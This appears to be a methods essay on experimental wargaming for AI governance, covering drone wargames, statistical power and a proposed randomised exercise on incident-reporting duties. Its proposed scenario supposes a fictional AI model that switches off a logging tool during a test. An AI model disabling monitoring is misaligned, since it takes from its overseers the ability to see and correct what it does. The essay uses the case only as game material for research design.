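The drone games show that a few runs can be enough to detect a very large effect. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2018) calls them "comparative wargames". National security professionals faced crises that were identical except that the aircraft was randomly assigned to be either a drone or crewed. According to Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, no team proposed retaliatory strikes after the enemy shot down a drone, while every team chose retaliation after the loss of a crewed aircraft.

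Suppose, to use invented numbers, that four teams played each version and four of the eight retaliated, all in the crewed-aircraft version. If the type of aircraft made no difference, those four would have retaliated in either version, and random assignment would put them all in the crewed-aircraft version only once in 70 tries. Such a clean split can be convincing even with eight teams, whereas 425 games of SIGNAL could not rule out a moderate effect in either direction. But the result still describes only the kind of people who played. Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019) raises the question of whether Chinese or Russian officers would respond the same way.

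### What control leaves out

Some wargamers think that experiments like these discard what makes games valuable, namely that players argue, misunderstand each other and think of things the designer didn't. An article in War on the Rocks argues that dismissing wargames for not being data-driven enough is like criticising a historian for not using regression, a statistical method.

In Lin-Greenberg's drone games, for example, players could choose between a crewed bomber and an uncrewed one with similar abilities. Many teams asked to send both, the crewed bomber to show resolve and the uncrewed one to show capability. A questionnaire that offered only those two options would not have revealed this preference.

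Lakkaraju and colleagues reply that an experiment is meant to test whether changing one condition changes behaviour, not to predict behaviour. Only the effect of that change has to carry over to real life, as is also the case when students stand in for officials.

This reply works when a distortion affects both versions equally, but the simplification may also change the effect being tested. SIGNAL's survey and game varied the same weapons and produced different results, so at least one of them must poorly predict what would happen in a real crisis. Similarly, if an AI law works mainly through phone calls between a regulator and a company's lawyers, a game without those calls might show no effect, and more runs wouldn't correct the mistake.

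The analogy with historians is also limited, because a historian can explain one war without statistics, but anyone who claims that a type of weapon generally makes wars more likely needs some kind of comparison. Reinhardt and colleagues therefore treat open and experimental games as complements. Workshops and tabletop exercises identify factors that might matter, and experiments test them. A later open exercise can show whether the effect still seems plausible when players can act freely.

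A game described as experimental can still be a poor experiment. According to another article in War on the Rocks, most of the self-described analytic wargames its authors had reviewed lacked adequate statistics or enough control runs.

### No randomised AI governance exercise so far

Nobody seems to have published an AI governance exercise that randomly assigned groups to different versions. In 2025, the European Leadership Network called for more experimental wargaming on AI and nuclear risk, but the recent example it cited, an exercise by the Institute for Security and Technology, was not specifically experimental. Epstein's study of an AI incident strictly controls its conditions, but its players follow a script, so it tests adjudicators rather than decision-makers.

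The Taiwan crisis game by Lamparth and colleagues comes closest to a randomized test of one factor in AI governance research. It randomly assigned human teams to conditions and involved an AI-enabled weapon, though it was about military escalation, not governing AI. It detected no effect of the weapon's accuracy or its crew's training, but it had only about 24 teams per setting. A study of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to about 45% in the share of teams making a given choice, and would often miss a smaller one. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a very large effect of accuracy than against a moderate one.

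### A proposal: incident reporting and delayed deployment

The following proposed study would test whether a legal duty to report safety incidents makes the leaders of an AI company delay deployment. Its numbers are assumptions.

Five players run a fictional company for 90 minutes, as chief executive and heads of safety, product, finance and legal. They plan to release a new model in a week, and a rival is about to release its own. Then an engineer reports that the model switched off a logging tool during a test, for reasons nobody understands. The team can order one more test before it decides on a release date.

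The law requires the company to report serious safety incidents to a regulator within three days in half of the runs, while reporting is voluntary in the other half. Both briefings mention incidents and the regulator, so a difference in outcomes can't arise merely because one group read the word "safety" and guessed what the researchers wanted.

The second factor is the players' knowledge of AI risk. All of them are managers who know little about AI. Half of the groups, chosen at random, get an hour's lesson on AI risk, and the rest get an hour on company finance. Crossing the two factors gives four combinations:

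| | Finance lesson | AI-risk lesson | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary reporting | 16 runs | 16 runs | 32 runs |
| Duty to report | 16 runs | 16 runs | 32 runs |

Every group gets the same role briefs, which state what each character believes about the model. The facilitator reads from a script, answers questions from a prepared list and makes no rulings. Each facilitator runs all four combinations equally often, so that one person's manner doesn't affect one combination more than the others.

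The hidden state is whether the model is dangerous. A computer chooses eight of the 16 runs in each combination to have a dangerous model. The extra test gives a warning 70% of the time if the model is dangerous and 30% of the time if it is harmless. The result arrives in a sealed envelope, and the facilitator doesn't know the hidden state. After deciding, the players read an account of what happened next, written for their choice and the hidden state, which gives them some stake in getting it right.

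The main outcome is whether the team sets a release date at least 30 days later than planned. The date is on the form, so the researchers don't need to judge the team's motives. They also record whether the team ordered the extra test, because a duty to report could discourage companies from looking for problems they would then have to report. Randomising the hidden state also lets the researchers check whether the duty mostly delays dangerous models or delays harmless ones just as often.

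### Why the study needs 64 runs

Suppose that 10% of teams would delay without the duty and 40% with it. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting this rise, which statisticians call 80% power, using a significance level of 5%. A standard formula gives the number of runs needed in each arm, meaning with the duty or without it:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

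Here p₁ is 0.10, p₂ is 0.40 and p̄ is their average, 0.25. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and the 0.84 to 80% power. Filling in the numbers gives

n = [1.96 × √0.375 + 0.84 × √0.33]² ÷ 0.30² = (1.200 + 0.483)² ÷ 0.09 ≈ 31.5

The study therefore needs 32 runs per arm, or 64 in all. Fisher's exact test, a more cautious method for small samples, would need about 38 per arm. Intelligence Rising's 43 runs took almost four years. If the researchers split 43 runs between the two arms, they would have only about a 63% chance of detecting the same rise.

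The number depends heavily on the size of the effect:

| Share of teams that delay with the duty, up from 10% | Runs per arm | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 100 | 200 |
| 40% | 32 | 64 |
| 60% | 14 | 28 |

Even a successful study would give only a rough estimate. If 3 of the 32 teams without the duty delayed, and 13 of the 32 teams with it did, the difference would be 31 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11 to 51. A government could conclude that the duty caused delays in this game, but it couldn't tell whether the effect was modest or large.

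The study is feasible by the standards of the field. It needs 320 players for two and a half hours each, including the lesson, which comes to 800 player hours. RAND's first 52 runs used more than 1,400 player hours.

### What it costs to test the interaction

The researchers might also want to know whether the duty affects informed and uninformed teams differently, which statisticians call an interaction. Suppose the duty raises delays from 10% to 55% among teams without the AI-risk lesson, but only from 10% to 25% among teams with it. The average rise is still 30 points, but the duty's effect is 30 points larger for uninformed teams.

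Detecting that difference with the same power takes about 54 runs in each combination, or 216 in all, with 1,080 players. It takes this many because each of the two effects is estimated from only half of the runs, and the difference between the effects carries the uncertainty of both estimates. If the effects differed by 15 points instead of 30, the total would be about 900 runs. The 64-run study should therefore report the interaction as a hint at most. Finding no significant interaction in 64 runs would be only weak evidence that knowledge doesn't matter.

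Shorter games would make more runs possible. Lakkaraju and Reddie estimate that the online version of SIGNAL takes 60 to 90 minutes, compared with two to four hours for the board game. Playing online also saves travel, but finding enough players can still be hard. Whetzel and colleagues had thousands of users and still couldn't count on three of them being online at once. Team members took turns on "play duty" to join people who were waiting. This helps keep a game running, but it would compromise an experiment if the analysis included those games. A shorter game also gives players less time to set aside their own views, so researchers should save time by cutting the background reading, not the discussion.

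A survey could present the same dilemma to 1,000 people for a fraction of the cost. Given SIGNAL's results, it would be unwise to treat the answers as a substitute for the game, but they could show whether an interaction looks large enough to justify 216 runs.

Language-model pilots like Hogan and Brennen's cost the least and can expose faults in the design. If nearly every simulated team delays even without the duty, the scenario may be so alarming that adding the duty can't increase delays much. The researchers can then make the scenario less alarming before checking it with a few human groups. Researchers shouldn't use a pilot to decide which factors matter to people. In Lamparth and colleagues' game, crew training affected GPT-3.5's decisions but had no detectable effect on the human teams'. Newer models may match people better, but researchers still need to check this.

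After the main study, a few runs with people who have led AI companies could check the direction of the effect, though not its size.

### Minimum safeguards for each kind of claim

An organiser needs fewer than 64 runs to show only that something could happen. The table gives the minimum requirements for each kind of claim, and each row adds to those above it.

| Claim | Runs and versions | Players | Scenario and adjudication | Record |
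|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something could happen | One run | Anyone who makes feasible moves, with a check by someone who knows the office | No far-fetched ruling on the path to the outcome | Who played, the scenario, and a log of important rulings |
| Why it might happen | Several runs with different groups | Some people with experience of comparable posts; private questions about beliefs and guesses before play | Briefs that state what characters know and believe; no hints about the hidden state | Players' reasons at the time, and who first raised each issue |
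| One factor changes the outcome | Random assignment to versions, with enough runs for the expected effect | Non-experts if necessary, then a few runs with real office-holders; for language models, a human comparison group | The same briefs and adjudication in every version; a random hidden state if there is one | An outcome and analysis plan from before the first run; results from every run |
| How often it would happen | Many runs, with starting scenarios in proportion to their real likelihood | Office-holders, or people who demonstrably decide as they do | Odds that match the real world, which nobody yet has for AGI | Dated forecasts, with scores against later events |
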